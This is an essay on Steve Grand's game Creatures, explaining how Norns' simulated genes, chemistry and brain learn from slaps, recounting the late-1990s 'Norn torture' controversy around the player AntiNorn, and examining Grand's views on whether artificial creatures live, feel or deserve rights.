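# Steve Grand on the moral status of artificial creatures, and the Norn torture controversy

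## What is a Norn, and what happens inside it when it is slapped?

Norns are the simulated animals of *Creatures*, a computer game that the British programmer Steve Grand designed in the 1990s. Players hatch them from eggs, feed them, teach them words and breed them. Within a few years of the game's release, some players were hurting Norns on purpose, and others protested that this was cruel. They disagreed about whether anyone can wrong a creature made of software, which depends partly on how a Norn works.

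Grand, born in 1958, taught himself biology and built the game at Millennium Interactive, a studio in Cambridge. According to Times Higher Education's *The self-taught star* (1998), he asked Dave Cliff, a researcher at the University of Sussex, to evaluate it, and Cliff was impressed enough to join the project as a consultant. Cliff's field was artificial life, the study and building of systems, often software, that reproduce processes found in living things. Grand later built a robot modelled on a baby orangutan.

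*Creatures* went on sale in Europe in November 1996 and in North America in July 1997, and by October 1998 it had sold 600,000 copies. The player appears in the game as a hand that can move objects, tickle a Norn to reward it and slap it to punish it, but cannot force a Norn to do anything. Norns share their world with Grendels, green creatures that carry disease, steal food and injure Norns, so a Norn can come to harm even if its owner is kind. *Artificial Life and the Web* (2014) describes how players soon traded Norns through their own websites. Several sequels followed.

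### Genes, chemistry and brain

In *Creatures*, a technical report that became a conference paper in 1997, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) explain that they had genes determine as much of a Norn's structure and function as possible. The genome is a string of bytes that encodes about 320 genes. A few set outward features such as hair colour, but most specify a working part: a chemical reaction, a receptor, a region of the brain. There is no gene for fearlessness or strength. When two Norns breed, the program splices their genomes together and adds a few random mutations, so the working parts can change from one generation to the next.

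Each chemical in a Norn is an arbitrary number from 0 to 255, paired with a second number for its concentration. Its only properties are the reactions that the genes list for it. Emitters release a chemical when some value in the body or brain changes, and receptors read a chemical's concentration and adjust a value somewhere else. The designers used these parts to build a simple metabolism, a crude immune system and, most importantly here, a set of drives.

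A drive is a simulated need represented by the level of a chemical, and a higher level means a more pressing need. Zucconi (2020), in *The AI of Creatures*, counts thirteen drives in the first game, including hunger, fear, loneliness, boredom and pain. Pain in a Norn is therefore the same type of quantity as hunger or boredom. Grand thought a simulated brain needed this sort of body around it, and wrote in his own 1997 article, *Creatures*, that "there is no such thing as half an organism".

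The brain has roughly 1,000 neurons in nine groups called lobes, with about 5,000 connections between the neurons. Three of these lobes matter for the slap. The Perception lobe gathers around 128 inputs from the senses and the drives. The Concept lobe has 640 cells, each of which takes one to four of those inputs and fires only when all of them are active, so each cell stands for a situation, such as "hungry, looking at food, food within reach". The Decision lobe has 16 cells, one for each possible action, though the first game left a few unused.

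Signals from the Concept lobe reach each Decision cell through two classes of connection, excitatory and inhibitory. Leaving aside some smoothing over time, the cell's activity is

(sum of weighted excitatory signals) − (sum of weighted inhibitory signals),

and the Norn performs whichever action has the most active cell. A separate mechanism selects one object at a time for its attention, and the action applies to that object.

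Learning consists of changes to the weights. Two chemicals drive it, one for reward and one for punishment, and both come out of reactions that involve the drives:

drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

Anything that makes a need worse therefore produces some of the punishment chemical, which makes the Norn less likely to repeat what it has just done. Anything that relieves an existing need produces reward. Food produces no reward for a Norn whose hunger is already at zero, which is why, as Grand and colleagues note, Norns learn to eat when hungry but not when full.

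### From the push to the slap

Suppose a Norn is standing next to a toy that its owner wants it to leave alone. The Norn's boredom is high, its attention is on the toy, and the toy is close. A Concept cell with those three inputs fires and signals the Decision cell for pushing. Pushing ranks above the other actions, so the program runs the script for a push.

After a Norn acts, the connections that took part in the decision stay open to change for a short time. The designers called this susceptibility. It rises in any connection carrying a signal to the cell for the current action, then decays. This lets the Norn learn from rewards and punishments that arrive a little after the act that earned them, as they often do. It also means that a slow owner may punish the wrong act.

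The owner slaps a Norn by clicking on its bottom, according to the Creatures Wiki, the players' encyclopedia of the series. This fires a neuron in the brain that exists to register slaps. The wiki says a slap raises both pain and punishment, and that a hit from another creature causes pain, without mentioning punishment. Grand and colleagues do not trace a slap chemical by chemical, but by their general rule it would release a raiser for the pain drive, which would then turn into pain and the punishment chemical. So the word "pain", as used of an animal, covers two separate things in a Norn, a level that stays up until something lowers it and a signal that alters the brain.

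The punishment chemical acts on inhibitory connections. If one that runs from an active Concept cell to the cell for pushing is still susceptible, its weight increases. In the designers' own account, the original incentive to push remains, but the inhibition against it becomes stronger. Zucconi instead describes punishment as weakening the connections that led to the bad decision.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the slap the cell for pushing received 100 units of excitation and 30 of inhibition, a net of 70, while the cell for retreating had a net of 50. The slap raises the pushing cell's inhibition to 65. The next time the Norn is bored and near a toy, the pushing cell has a net of 35 and the retreating cell still has 50, so the Norn backs away.

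How long the effect of a slap lasts depends on two weights in each connection, one short-term and one long-term. The slap shifts the short-term weight at once. That weight then drifts back towards the long-term weight, which moves more slowly towards it. A single slap therefore leaves the Norn strongly disinclined to push for a while and slightly disinclined afterwards, and the effects of repeated slaps build up. Grand and colleagues chose this arrangement because a situation "may not always be as bad as first experience suggests". Because the brain represents toys as a class, a slap for pushing one toy makes the Norn less inclined to push any of them.

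The method can fail because the slap has to outweigh any reward from the same act. Pushing the toy probably relieved some boredom, which produced reward and strengthened the excitatory connections for pushing it. Some Norns also respond weakly to punishment. A player's blog post, *the most boring colortrue creature ever* (2021), describes a Norn called Gaius who kept hitting another Norn. The player took him to a training dummy and slapped him several times whenever he hit it, but each time Gaius looked at the hand and hit the dummy again. A chart of his chemistry showed that tickling had produced a tall spike of reward, while three or four slaps together had produced a barely visible bump of punishment.

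Genes can even reverse the effect of a slap. A player made a breed for *Creatures 2* called Confused Norns. According to the Creatures Wiki, a slap lowers their need for pleasure and releases other positive chemicals, while a tickle raises their pain. Their facial expressions are also reversed, so a happy one looks shocked. Anyone judging by expression would think a slap had hurt such a Norn when its drives had improved. A slap is therefore bad for a Norn only if its genes make it so, and the Norn's expression is poor evidence of whether they do.

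The programmers wrote the rules for neurons and reactions, a script for each action and each object, and the genome of the first generation. By Zucconi's count, that genome includes 19 instincts, which are genes that deliver reward or punishment during sleep so that a Norn learns, for example, to eat when hungry or to push when its owner types "push". The programmers did not program Norns to avoid the toy. The Concept cells start with random connections, and whether a given Norn avoids toys depends on what has happened to it. The literature calls such behaviour emergent because it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody programmed it directly. Grand and colleagues also saw Norns apparently cooperating over a ball, and chases that looked like the result of unrequited love, but they warned that it was very hard to separate real social behaviour from the observer's habit of seeing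 human motives everywhere.

### Habit machines

In a chapter published in 2000, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine granted that Norns seem to pursue goals, but called them "habit machines" that respond in a learned way to particular stimuli. They rejected the idea that a slapped Norn has understood that the hand will hit it if it pushes the toy.

Dickinson had drawn this distinction two years earlier in a workshop abstract printed in KLI's *Evolution of Cognition* (1998). A goal-directed action requires believing that the action causes some outcome and valuing that outcome, while a habit requires only a link between a situation and a response. The two can look identical, so psychologists separate them by changing the value of the outcome. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, for example by making the rat ill after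 it eats some away from the lever, and then gives it the lever again. The rat will press less if it had been pressing because it knew that this brings food and it wanted the food, but will carry on as before if pressing was a habit. In lecture slides on this experiment, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill quotes Dickinson's 1985 conclusion that laboratory rats fit the goal-directed model, although some of their pressing continued regardless.

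A Norn built to the published design should fail this test. Its connections record how well an action has turned out in a given situation, but not what the action leads to. Suppose a Norn has learned to push a machine that dispenses cheese, and its owner then feeds it poisoned cheese far from the machine. The connections for pushing the machine are idle when the poison takes effect, so their weights don't change, and the Norn will keep pushing until pushing itself brings punishment. A Norn stops eating when full because hunger is one of the inputs that make up the situation, which doesn't require a judgement about what food is worth.

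The designers would probably have agreed, since they described their own model as "primitively Behaviorist" and said that it severely limited what a Norn's mind could do. The word "habit" needs some care, though. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, points out that experimenters define habits as links that form through repetition, regardless of reward. By that definition a Norn has hardly any habits, because reward and punishment shape everything it learns. Dickinson and Balleine's main point still applies: a Norn has no representation of a slap that has not happened yet. Even when its fear level is high, it cannot dread the next slap, if dreading something means expecting it. Much of what makes torture terrible for a human being is therefore missing.

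Whether a slap can wrong the Norn is a question about moral status. A being has moral status if what others do to it matters for its own sake. Someone who kicks a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, whereas smashing the neighbour's vase wrongs only the neighbour. The usual reason given for the difference is that the dog is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Grand and colleagues stopped short of claiming that their creatures were alive in 1996, but by 2000 Grand was "happy to call them alive", in an interview that Stanford University's *Creatures* quotes. Even so, a living thing need not be sentient, and most people assume that grass is not.

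Pain stops an animal from repeating what damaged it. People who cannot feel pain can still detect pressure and differences in temperature, but as children they often bite their own mouths and tongues badly, and many die young of repeated injuries or overheating, according to University of Minnesota Libraries' *The Good Things About Pain*. In a Norn, the punishment signal serves the same purpose, and the designers explain every step of the process in their paper without mentioning experience. Animals may not need experience for this either. Anselme (2016) argues that the brain processes behind "wanting" and "liking", which guide behaviour towards rewards, operate below the level of consciousness. If something similar holds for punishment, a creature could learn from a slap without feeling it. Gaius's owner could see on his chart how much punishment chemical each slap released, but could not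 tell from it whether the slap hurt.

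## Who tortured Norns, and how did other players react?

Most players of *Creatures* slapped a Norn sooner or later. In *I bred a monster on my computer*, published in *The Independent* the month the game came out, Moreton (1996) described a Norn called Mikey, who would rather press a lift button than eat and who disobeyed however often Moreton slapped him. Moreton was trying to teach Mikey something, whereas "Norn torture", as players came to call it, meant hurting Norns for its own sake, by beating and starving them, leaving them to the Grendels, or rewriting their genes so that they would always be afraid or in pain. The line between discipline and torture was not sharp, and the Creatures Wiki mentions an argument that they differ only in degree.

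The fullest account of the controversy comes from the journalist Mark Frauenfelder, who interviewed AntiNorn, the best-known torturer, for Wired's website. Wired no longer carries the piece, but Frauenfelder has reprinted a slightly edited version in his newsletter, The Magnet, as part of *The Norn Torturer*. Most other information comes from encyclopedias that fans wrote later.

### The website

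Players met on alt.games.creatures, a public Usenet discussion board where Grand also posted. A later thread, *Are they alive?*, reproduces a 1997 message in which he told players that his Norns were "clearly in safe hands".

Probably in the same year, someone using the name NornAbuse posted on the newsgroup that he loved to beat his Norns for no reason. AntiNorn thought the post was an obvious troll, meant to provoke angry replies, and players did reply angrily. He wondered how they would react to a website with pictures of abused Norns and copies of them to download, so he made one called Tortured Norns and announced it on the newsgroup. He meant to keep it up for only a few days, so he put it on GeoCities, a free web host, but the response was so large that he changed his mind.

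According to the Creatures Wiki, AntiNorn went on to add more tortured Norns to his site, along with more pictures, recipes for cooking Norns, and add-ons for hurting them. Players called add-ons COBs, short for Creatures Objects, and most were harmless things like toys and furniture. In *Loading World*, a doctoral thesis on games of this kind, Mackie describes pictures of Norns in submissive poses, speaking equally helpless words. AntiNorn had produced these pictures by continually slapping his Norns and teaching them what to say, and the Norns became withdrawn, cowardly and confused. That is believable, since an owner who slaps a Norn for everything discourages everything it tries.

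Other torturers occasionally wrote to AntiNorn, and he admitted that some of their emails gave him the creeps. A few similar sites appeared, though none attracted as much attention. The wiki also describes Feral Farms, by a player called Melantha Bacchae, as somewhat less contentious.

### Slave

The first Norn AntiNorn offered for download was a female called Slave. According to her entry in the Creatures Wiki, he had taught her to call the player's hand "God". She had a genetic alcohol problem and arrived in her new owner's game with a high level of the poison glycotoxin in her blood. The only remedy was to inject her with a large amount of glycogen, the chemical Norns use to store energy, and then keep checking the level. AntiNorn described her as beaten senseless and abused by Grendels, and said that visitors to the original site could listen to her being slapped to death. Because Slave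 was a file, other players could still import a living copy after she had died in one game.

Slave's file contained her training and the state of her blood as well as her genes. A patient owner might be able to retrain her and could treat the poison, but neither would change the gene behind her alcohol problem. She could pass that gene on to her young, and Norns mate without their owner's help. Someone who nursed Slave and let her live among healthy Norns could therefore end up with young Norns that had the same problem, without knowing why.

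This delighted AntiNorn. He wrote that just about every Norn lover had imported Slave and unwittingly bred from her, and had therefore "basically tortured generations of newborns". He had no way of counting how many players had done so, and he was taunting the people who had condemned him, so "just about every" was probably a boast.

### When it happened

The reprinted interview is dated "6 December 30, 1998", which is garbled and too late. In the interview, AntiNorn says he plans no major changes to the site until *Creatures 2* comes out, but the sequel went on sale in North America on 28 August 1998 and in Britain that September.

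The better clues point to the turn of the previous year. Frauenfelder mentions that he had written about Norn breeders "a couple of weeks ago". The editors of Fanlore, an encyclopedia of fan communities, date that earlier article to 1997 and the interview to 1998. If they have both years right, the interview appeared in about the first half of January 1998. (A slip for 30 December 1997 would fit the other clues almost as well.)

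AntiNorn also said he had been playing for a little over a year. That fits an interview in January 1998 if he had a copy from the European release of November 1996. If he waited for the North American release in July 1997, the interview would date from August 1998, just before the sequel came out, and Fanlore's date for the breeders' article would have to be wrong. January seems more likely, since it requires only that an American sailor got a European copy, but August is possible.

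By the time of the interview, players had sent AntiNorn hate mail and organised a petition against him, and several had downloaded his Norns, restored them to health and put them back online. This probably took weeks, so if the interview dates from January, the Tortured Norns site opened in 1997, most likely late in the year.

### AntiNorn's reasons

AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that he was in his late twenties, serving in the US Navy, and a "hard-core Internet addict". Mackie calls him an ex-marine. The interview is the more reliable source, although it too relies on an anonymous man's account of himself.

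He said his original motive was curiosity about how players would react, but he was also bored with them. He estimated that 95 per cent of *Creatures* websites were "cutesy", full of Norn romance stories and add-ons that healed everything. He thought that players had exhausted the loving and nurturing side of the game, and that the community had become stagnant and needed a site like his to liven it up. He liked giving bored breeders a challenge and found it fascinating to be the bad guy.

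Frauenfelder asked AntiNorn whether he really enjoyed torturing Norns. He said yes, but added that he enjoyed every part of the game, including breeding, teaching and even rehabilitating them. This makes it hard to tell how much of his behavior was sadism and how much was provocation. He could have faked the pictures if he only wanted to upset people, but he did the work of raising damaged Norns and evidently liked it. Still, he talked much more about the players than about the Norns, and when Frauenfelder asked what he had learned, he spoke only about people. He said that most of the supposedly loving players were "vindictive, hateful people who lack a firm grip on reality", but that quite a few others had been willing to learn genetics and programming to repair his Norns.

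Later writers have described his motives differently. Fanlore's editors write that he claimed to be helping people learn to rehabilitate abused animals, which makes him sound more public-spirited than he did in the interview. *Making Right(s) Decision*, a 2005 conference paper by Kim, describes an aggressive player who "wanted to sell his tortured Norn", but Frauenfelder describes downloads and never mentions a sale.

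### Threats

AntiNorn began receiving death threats almost as soon as he announced the site. Frauenfelder printed one of the emails, whose writer promised to beat, inject and nearly starve AntiNorn, much as he had treated his Norns, and then let him go, so that he would know how they felt. AntiNorn said he had expected such mail and mostly found it funny. He was disturbed, however, that the large majority of the people threatening him were, he said, children aged 12 to 16.

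Nearly all of this comes from AntiNorn. Frauenfelder does not identify any of the senders or report speaking to one, and the Creatures Wiki says only that AntiNorn "reports" having received death threats on several occasions. AntiNorn wanted a reaction and enjoyed playing the villain, so he had some reason to exaggerate. Still, players were openly hostile to him on the newsgroup, and it would be surprising if none had gone further in private. Grand believed him, and later objected that players had shown more regard for Norns than for a man's life. Mackie mentions only one threat, perhaps because Frauenfelder printed only one.

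The claim about the senders' ages is harder to accept, because AntiNorn could judge them only from what the senders wrote, and it suited him to present his enemies as overwrought children. Children did play the game. In the comments on a much later Reddit post by SplurgyA, one player remembers hearing about Norn torture at about the age of ten and staying out of it, wanting only to take care of the Norns. Some of the threats plausibly came from children, but no independent source supports the claim that "the large majority" did.

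### The petition and other protests

The most organised protest came from a player called Eagle Woman, who coordinated a website called the Creatures-United Tribe. The website Tortured Norns belonged to the Worldwide Norn Association webring, a set of websites linked in a loop so that a visitor could click from each to the next. Eagle Woman petitioned to have the site expelled, saying that children who reached it through the links would suffer "emotional child abuse". She collected 60 signatures, but the ring's owner did not act.

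Sixty is a small number for this community, which had set up more than 400 websites about the game by October 1998, when Sharples reviewed the sequel in *Mike Sharples experiences the intellectual thrill and moral challenge of cyberbiology*. AntiNorn thought that the petition had been poorly promoted, because many people on the newsgroup believed it would remove his site from the web altogether, and some of Eagle Woman's own supporters advertised it that way. If he was right, some players who disliked the site were unwilling to silence it. He added, after the petition had failed, that Eagle Woman had never contacted him, and that he would probably have left the ring if she had asked him to and explained why.

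According to the Creatures Wiki, other players tried several times to get the whole site taken down by complaining that it broke the rules of its web host, GeoCities. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder he was surprised that GeoCities had never contacted him about the site's content. He had also heard nothing from CyberLife, the company behind the game. Either the complaints came after the interview or GeoCities ignored them.

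Some players founded a protest group called Equal Rights For Norns. Fanlore lists a Rights for Norns Society among the groups that formed on the newsgroup, which may be the same group under another name. Many people simply expressed their disgust in public. People on the newsgroup also argued about whether Norns were alive, and a minority worried that the torture sites would encourage violence towards real animals. An earlier version of the Creatures Wiki article covers the threats, the protest group, the complaints to the host and the argument about whether Norns were alive. The minority's worry appears only in the longer version, so it is less well supported, though the account of it may be just as accurate.

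### Rescue and adoption

Several players downloaded the tortured Norns, nursed them back to health and happiness, and offered the recovered Norns on their own websites. They were the only opponents who helped the Norns themselves, and the ones who took up the challenge AntiNorn had set. Rescuing a Norn could take skill. Players had already organised a "Norn Genome Project" to work out the Norns' genetic code before the developers released it, and a rescuer with that knowledge could try to repair a fault that kindness and injections could not fix. AntiNorn had some interesting conversations with the rescuers and said he learned from them.

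Mackie gives the rescues a larger place in the game's history. He writes in his introduction that players responded to the affair by setting up numerous "adoption agencies", where others could foster the neglected Norns. Later in the thesis he claims more narrowly that players had traded Norns over the internet from the beginning, but that calling this "adoption" instead of "trading" began with AntiNorn. Players then came to use the word for every kind of exchange, even when breeders were simply sharing Norns they were proud of.

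He is right that the trading came first. One of the breeders in Frauenfelder's earlier article, Rob Sedgebeer, had created a site called The Creatures Exchange, so on Fanlore's dating players had a place to swap Norns by 1997. It is less clear whether they also had adoption sites by then. The Creatures Wiki describes a Norn Adoption Center, where players without a website could upload Norns for others to take, and mentions another for the first game, but gives no date for either. The interview gives Mackie little support, since the rescuers in it "download" and "rehabilitate" Norns, and nobody speaks of adopting one.

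The word could also have come from elsewhere. Another commenter on SplurgyA's post recalls playing *Creatures* at about eleven, in the same period as the *Catz* and *Dogz* games, when people ran websites offering virtual pets for adoption. The commenter and a younger sister had one, along with an "anti abuse" site. If owners of virtual cats and dogs were already talking this way, Norn owners did not need to learn it from AntiNorn. He probably did give them a reason to take in a Norn other than its colour or genes, which was that someone had mistreated it.

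### What became of the site

Tortured Norns stayed online for years after the petition. By August 2000 it had moved from GeoCities to a HomeCreatures address. Fanlore lists a fan site of that name, founded in 1999, which hosted interviews with the game's developers. If the two are the same, AntiNorn's site was hosted by part of the community that was supposed to have shunned him. No source explains why he moved, or whether GeoCities forced him out.

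The site later disappeared. In *Anti Norn?*, redhammer, who had looked for it "for ages", asked the newsgroup whether anyone had kept a copy. Another player doubted that anyone had, and could offer only a link to an Internet Archive snapshot from 23 August 2000.

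## What has Steve Grand said about whether his creatures live, feel or have rights?

Grand expected players like AntiNorn. In an early design note for the game, he foresaw one who would "butcher mercilessly". The note probably dates from the early 1990s, since he began work on the project in 1992 and Zucconi mentions his 1993 article *Small Furry Creatures: The Mythography*.

In 1997, Grand posted a newsgroup message asking players what they thought Norns were. He was about to speak at a conference on whether software could ever be truly alive, and he invited everyone to argue about it or at least vote. In the message, which nornagon later reposted, he wrote that he had "certainly intended to make norns real living things", or as near to it as he could get, but that his own views were complex and hard to describe. That same year, he called *Creatures* a "frivolous but popular piece of entertainment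 software" in the magazine *IEEE Expert*, as quoted on Stanford University's page on the game.

By 2000 he sounded surer. He told *New Scientist* that anything that reproduces or metabolises could count as alive, and that Norns did both. In a magazine column from about the same time, he wrote that mindless parts such as neurones and genes combine into "something with a mind of its own", and that he had attempted "the same trick in software". In his book *Creation*, also published in 2000, he called the game "probably the closest thing there has been to a new form of life" in four billion years, according to *The emotional machine*, a January 2002 Salon interview with him.

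The Salon interview is his fullest statement on the subject. Together with a later one, which Nason (2007) published as *Steve Grand*, it yields four claims:

1. A system that persists by adapting is alive.
2. Norns are therefore alive, though "not very".
3. Norns are not conscious, because they have no imagination.
4. Machines with feelings would deserve the same rights as other living things, though nobody yet knows what those rights should be.

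### Life as a pattern that keeps itself going

Grand's working definition of life is that "any system which manages to persist by adapting is alive". It doesn't mention flesh or protein because he thinks arrangement matters and people are too preoccupied with what things are made of. Otherwise, he told Salon, a painting would be no more exciting than a lump of paper. An artist's online notes on his work, *Inevitable Life*, quote a passage from *Creation* in which Grand says that life is built out of atoms but made of "loops of causal flow". If he is right, such a pattern in a computer is alive for the same reason as one in a biological organism.

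Grand gave *New Scientist* a slightly different definition. Defining life by reproduction or metabolism includes mules, which are usually sterile but digest food, and perhaps wildfires, which consume fuel and spread. Defining it by adaptation excludes wildfires but seems to include a company that changes its products to stay in business. Norns meet both definitions. Each one adapts by learning, and their descendants adapt by evolving, sometimes further than Grand is likely to have wanted. According to Abnormal Diversity's *Watching A God At Work* (2011), a blog post by a player who was backing his later work, all Norns eventually evolve to be immortal because their chemistry does not have to conserve energy.

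This definition is so broad that it settles little about how anyone should treat a Norn, since Grand's examples of living things include a cherry tree, a mushroom and a bacterium. He admitted that it misses the "richness and excitement" of being alive. He may have meant that Norns lack this richness when he called them "not very alive", because the definition has no degrees and he didn't offer a scale.

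In *Creation* he came closer to connecting life with ethics. *Inevitable Life* quotes him as writing that people treat living and non-living things very differently, and that the deepest difference may lie in how they apply morals. Apparently he also wrote there that nobody accuses an avalanche of murder. But that example shows only that some things cannot do wrong. A newborn baby cannot commit murder either, yet people can wrong a baby. Even if only living things can have moral status, it doesn't follow that all of them do.

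### Consciousness as imagination

Grand said he didn't mind suggesting that Norns were alive, "but they're certainly not conscious". The first reason he gave was that they had no imagination. They react to their surroundings but can't think ahead or build models in their heads. They can't worry about what you think of them, because they can't imagine being you. Dickinson and Balleine had reached much the same conclusion when they called Norns habit machines. In 2011 Grand said that Norns could learn but not think.

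Grand used "imagination" broadly, to mean the brain's ability to simulate the world. He told Nason that by the time a brain has processed what the senses deliver, the event is already over. An animal that relied on this delayed information could not cope with a fast-moving world. A tennis player, for example, would always swing too late. He thought the brain therefore runs a simulation of the world slightly ahead of the senses, and that this simulation is the world we are conscious of. The brain can also run the simulation forward to make a plan, change a detail to see what would happen, take up someone else's point of view, or picture things that don't exist. He believed that consciousness emerges from this kind of simulation.

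Grand told Nason that he "chose to cheat a lot" in *Creatures* because it was a product that had to work. When a Norn looks at a carrot, it receives a signal on its "food" neuron, rather than patches of colour that it must interpret as a carrot. A slap also doesn't teach a Norn to picture the next one.

Grand applied the criterion to animals. He was fairly confident that elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees are conscious in this way, and guessed that the duck-billed platypus is not. He thought this kind of consciousness requires a brain that combines signals coming up from the senses with signals going down from attention and the will, and he suspected that this arrangement mostly evolved after the first mammals. A rat might therefore be conscious while a bat is not, though he said he was not at all sure of his facts.

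The criterion seems to cover only one kind of consciousness. A creature without imagination can't dread a slap, but it is much less obvious that the slap can't hurt. Someone in severe pain may stop planning or imagining anything, yet the pain is just as bad. Grand partly allowed for this, since he doubted that consciousness was all or nothing and spoke of "the kind of awareness" he had been describing. But if there are other kinds, a lack of imagination doesn't rule out Norns having one of them.

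Earlier in the Salon interview, Grand had said only that he had "reason to suppose" that Norns were not conscious, which suits his evidence better than his later, stronger wording. He had designed their brains, so he could be certain that they had no imagination, but not that consciousness requires it. In 2007 he said that nobody yet had a clue what consciousness is.

Grand thought that software could be conscious. Nason asked him about the philosopher John Searle, who argues that a computer could reproduce intelligent behaviour without being conscious. Grand agreed that copying outward behaviour was futile, but thought that if physical neurons could be conscious together, simulated ones could too. In Searle's best-known argument, a person follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Grand replied that no single neuron understands Chinese either. So in his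 view, Norns lacked consciousness because of their design, not because they were software, and better-designed creatures might have it. A description of *Creation* reprinted on the web page *Steve Grand* gives his next aim as building the world's first conscious machine, which implies he didn't think he had already built one.

### Feelings and rights

Salon's interviewer asked whether people would feel differently about machines if they knew the machines had feelings. Grand answered that people would have to grant such machines "the same rights" as other living things, though he added that we don't know what those rights ought to be, even for cows and children. Humans breed cows, shoot them and eat them, which he called "a pretty strange kind of thing to do". His promise is therefore weaker than it first sounds, because a machine with the rights that cows have now would not be safe from its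 owner.

It is also unclear which machines he had in mind. Earlier in the interview he had said that emotions change how we act, so that the same person can walk angrily or cheerfully, and that they let us measure whether things are going well or badly, without which we could never learn. He had given Norns emotions "the simplest possible way", by representing each mental state as a chemical state, and he said that human emotions are chemical states too.

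If a feeling is a state that does those two jobs, Norns have feelings and would already deserve rights by Grand's rule. The players who campaigned against AntiNorn would then have been right about the main point. If a feeling has to be conscious, Norns have none, and the rule doesn't yet apply to them.

The second reading fits more of what he said. He denied that love is "nothing but a chemical", arguing that the complicated part is whatever lets us realise that we are falling in love. He spoke of machines with emotions as still to come. In 2007 he told Nason that it was hard to settle "which creatures deserve rights" without understanding what minds are, which suggests that he saw minds as the basis for rights. But he also promised machines the rights of other *living* things, and he counted Norns as living. The passages of *Creation* quoted in *Inevitable Life* do not settle the matter,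 because in them he connects morals with life and does not mention feeling.

A drawback of the second reading is that if rights require conscious feeling, and consciousness requires imagination, a platypus may have no rights at all. Grand never drew that conclusion, and his discomfort about cows suggests he would have disliked it.

### His view of AntiNorn

Grand told Salon that he had never been able to decide whether there was something wrong with AntiNorn or "whether he has a point to make", though he suspected that the site was tongue-in-cheek. He objected more firmly that the people who threatened AntiNorn valued Norns above a man's life. He had already made that complaint in *Creation* about much of the hate mail, according to *Seduced by the simulated life*, Times Higher Education's review of the book.

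He did not say that AntiNorn had wronged the Norns, which is another reason to think he didn't believe they had rights. He also didn't say that the players were silly to care. He had deliberately made it easy to see Norns as people, because he was designing a game. His mother once cried when the program crashed while one Norn was chasing another in what looked like a love affair, and he took this as a sign that he was making progress. He conceded that players sometimes read too much into their Norns, but said the same was probably true of dog owners, and perhaps of parents.

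Grand most valued Norns for making people ask when life starts and stops, and "whether it's OK to be cruel to these things or not". He said that if this was all he ever achieved, it would be great. Nine years later he returned to the idea in a comment under the Abnormal Diversity post. The comment is signed "Steve" and is evidently his. He wrote that one of his main reasons for studying artificial life was to offer people an alternative "species" that would challenge their unquestioned assumptions about how they treat more familiar creatures, including each other. AntiNorn helped him do that, since few players can have thought harder about cruelty to Norns than those who argued about the Tortured Norns site.

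### Machines that enjoy their work

Grand thought future machines could have feelings and still be useful. Asked what an intelligent car would be like, he said we used to have intelligent cars and called them horses. They knew the way home, refuelled themselves and made new cars. He said an intelligent car would likewise enjoy a good drive and take pride in not knocking people down.

Grand was joking, but he also argued that people needn't fear such machines. Humans are miserable, he said, largely because most of them have to do things they hate, and they envy anyone who doesn't. They also live among concrete with emotions that evolved for life in the jungle. A designer can avoid both problems by tuning a machine's emotions to its job and surroundings. A machine that likes its work has no reason to envy anyone or to want to take over the world.

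The philosopher Mark Walker published an objection to this kind of plan in 2006, using an imaginary robot servant called the Mary Poppins 3000. Most people would be appalled if a company genetically engineered human beings to be eager servants. Walker argued that if a robot has a mind like ours, making it eager to serve is wrong for the same reason, however cheerful it is.

Another philosopher, Steve Petersen, replied in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that it is surprisingly hard to say what would be wrong with engineering the humans. They would be doing what they wanted, and they would never have existed without the engineering, so it is difficult to show that it harmed them. The engineering could still be wrong under some moral theories, such as one on which humans have a natural way of flourishing that it would frustrate. But a robot has no earlier nature to frustrate, so those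 theories give no reason to object to willing robots.

Petersen's reply is a strong answer to the complaint that the servant is worse off, but a weaker one to the suspicion that nobody should shape another mind's desires for their own convenience. Grand had already conceded, when the interviewer asked, that a machine that could enjoy its work would also have to be able to decide that it no longer did. He thought anything really intelligent must be free, though "no freer than we are".

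That makes his machines less like Walker's servants and more like horses, which can refuse. But he did not say what should happen when a machine refuses. If the owner has to let it go, the machine is closer to an employee than to a car. But if the owner may retune its emotions until it likes the work again, it has very little freedom to refuse.

### Since 2011

In 2011 Grand raised more than $50,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to build Grandroids, a new species of virtual animal. He promised backers "real alien life forms" and "genuine artificial life". *The Brain in the Machine*, an undated How We Get To Next profile from about 2015, reports that the animals hunted small green creatures called throgs. If they couldn't see any, they remembered where they had last seen some and planned a route there. They slept at night, and Grand said they needed to dream to consolidate their memories.

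Planning a route to something out of sight is a modest form of what Grand calls imagination, so by his own criterion Grandroids had a better claim to consciousness than Norns did, and hurting one would be harder to excuse. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that people should immediately stop building artificially intelligent robots because of the suffering they might add to the world. The profile reports that Grand dismissed this argument along with Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. But the reply it quotes, that "the automation which today calls itself AI" will not lead to sentient beings, doesn't answer Metzinger, whose argument applies to anyone trying to create a sentient being by any method, including Grand.

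He showed some concern about the problem. In 2014 he gave a talk on consciousness at TEDxOporto, a conference in Portugal. The blurb, which Malkin (2014) posted in *Steve Grand at TEDx!*, urges people to understand consciousness soon, "before we cause our fellow sentient beings more suffering than we would wish". It does not specify whether those beings are animals, machines or both.

Grandroids has since become Phantasia, a virtual nature reserve for creatures that Grand hopes will develop simple intentions, feelings, hopes and dreams. In *Φαντασία*, posted on its website in about 2024, he said he had wanted the Norns to be beings that people could "legitimately care about", which meant that he shouldn't lie to them. He therefore made the Norns "as real and 'honest'" as he could at the time. In another post, *Welcome back part 3*, he says the new creatures deserve the players' "love and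 interest". This is warmer than anything he told Salon, but a creature can deserve interest without having rights, and he doesn't mention rights in either post.

His latest known post, *Ooh, apparently I'm still alive!*, probably dates from April 2025. He wrote it after a *Guardian* article compared him to a fictional programmer in the television series *Black Mirror*, and it doesn't mention language models or machine sentience. The closest he has come to discussing them is a remark in the 2015 profile, years before the first chatbots built on large language models, that the AI of the day would not lead to "sentient, generally intelligent beings". Such systems have become far more generally capable than he expected, but that doesn't show whether he was wrong about sentience, because he holds that intelligent behaviour alone doesn't prove that something has a conscious mind.

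## Can it be wrong to torture a Norn, and who has used the case since?

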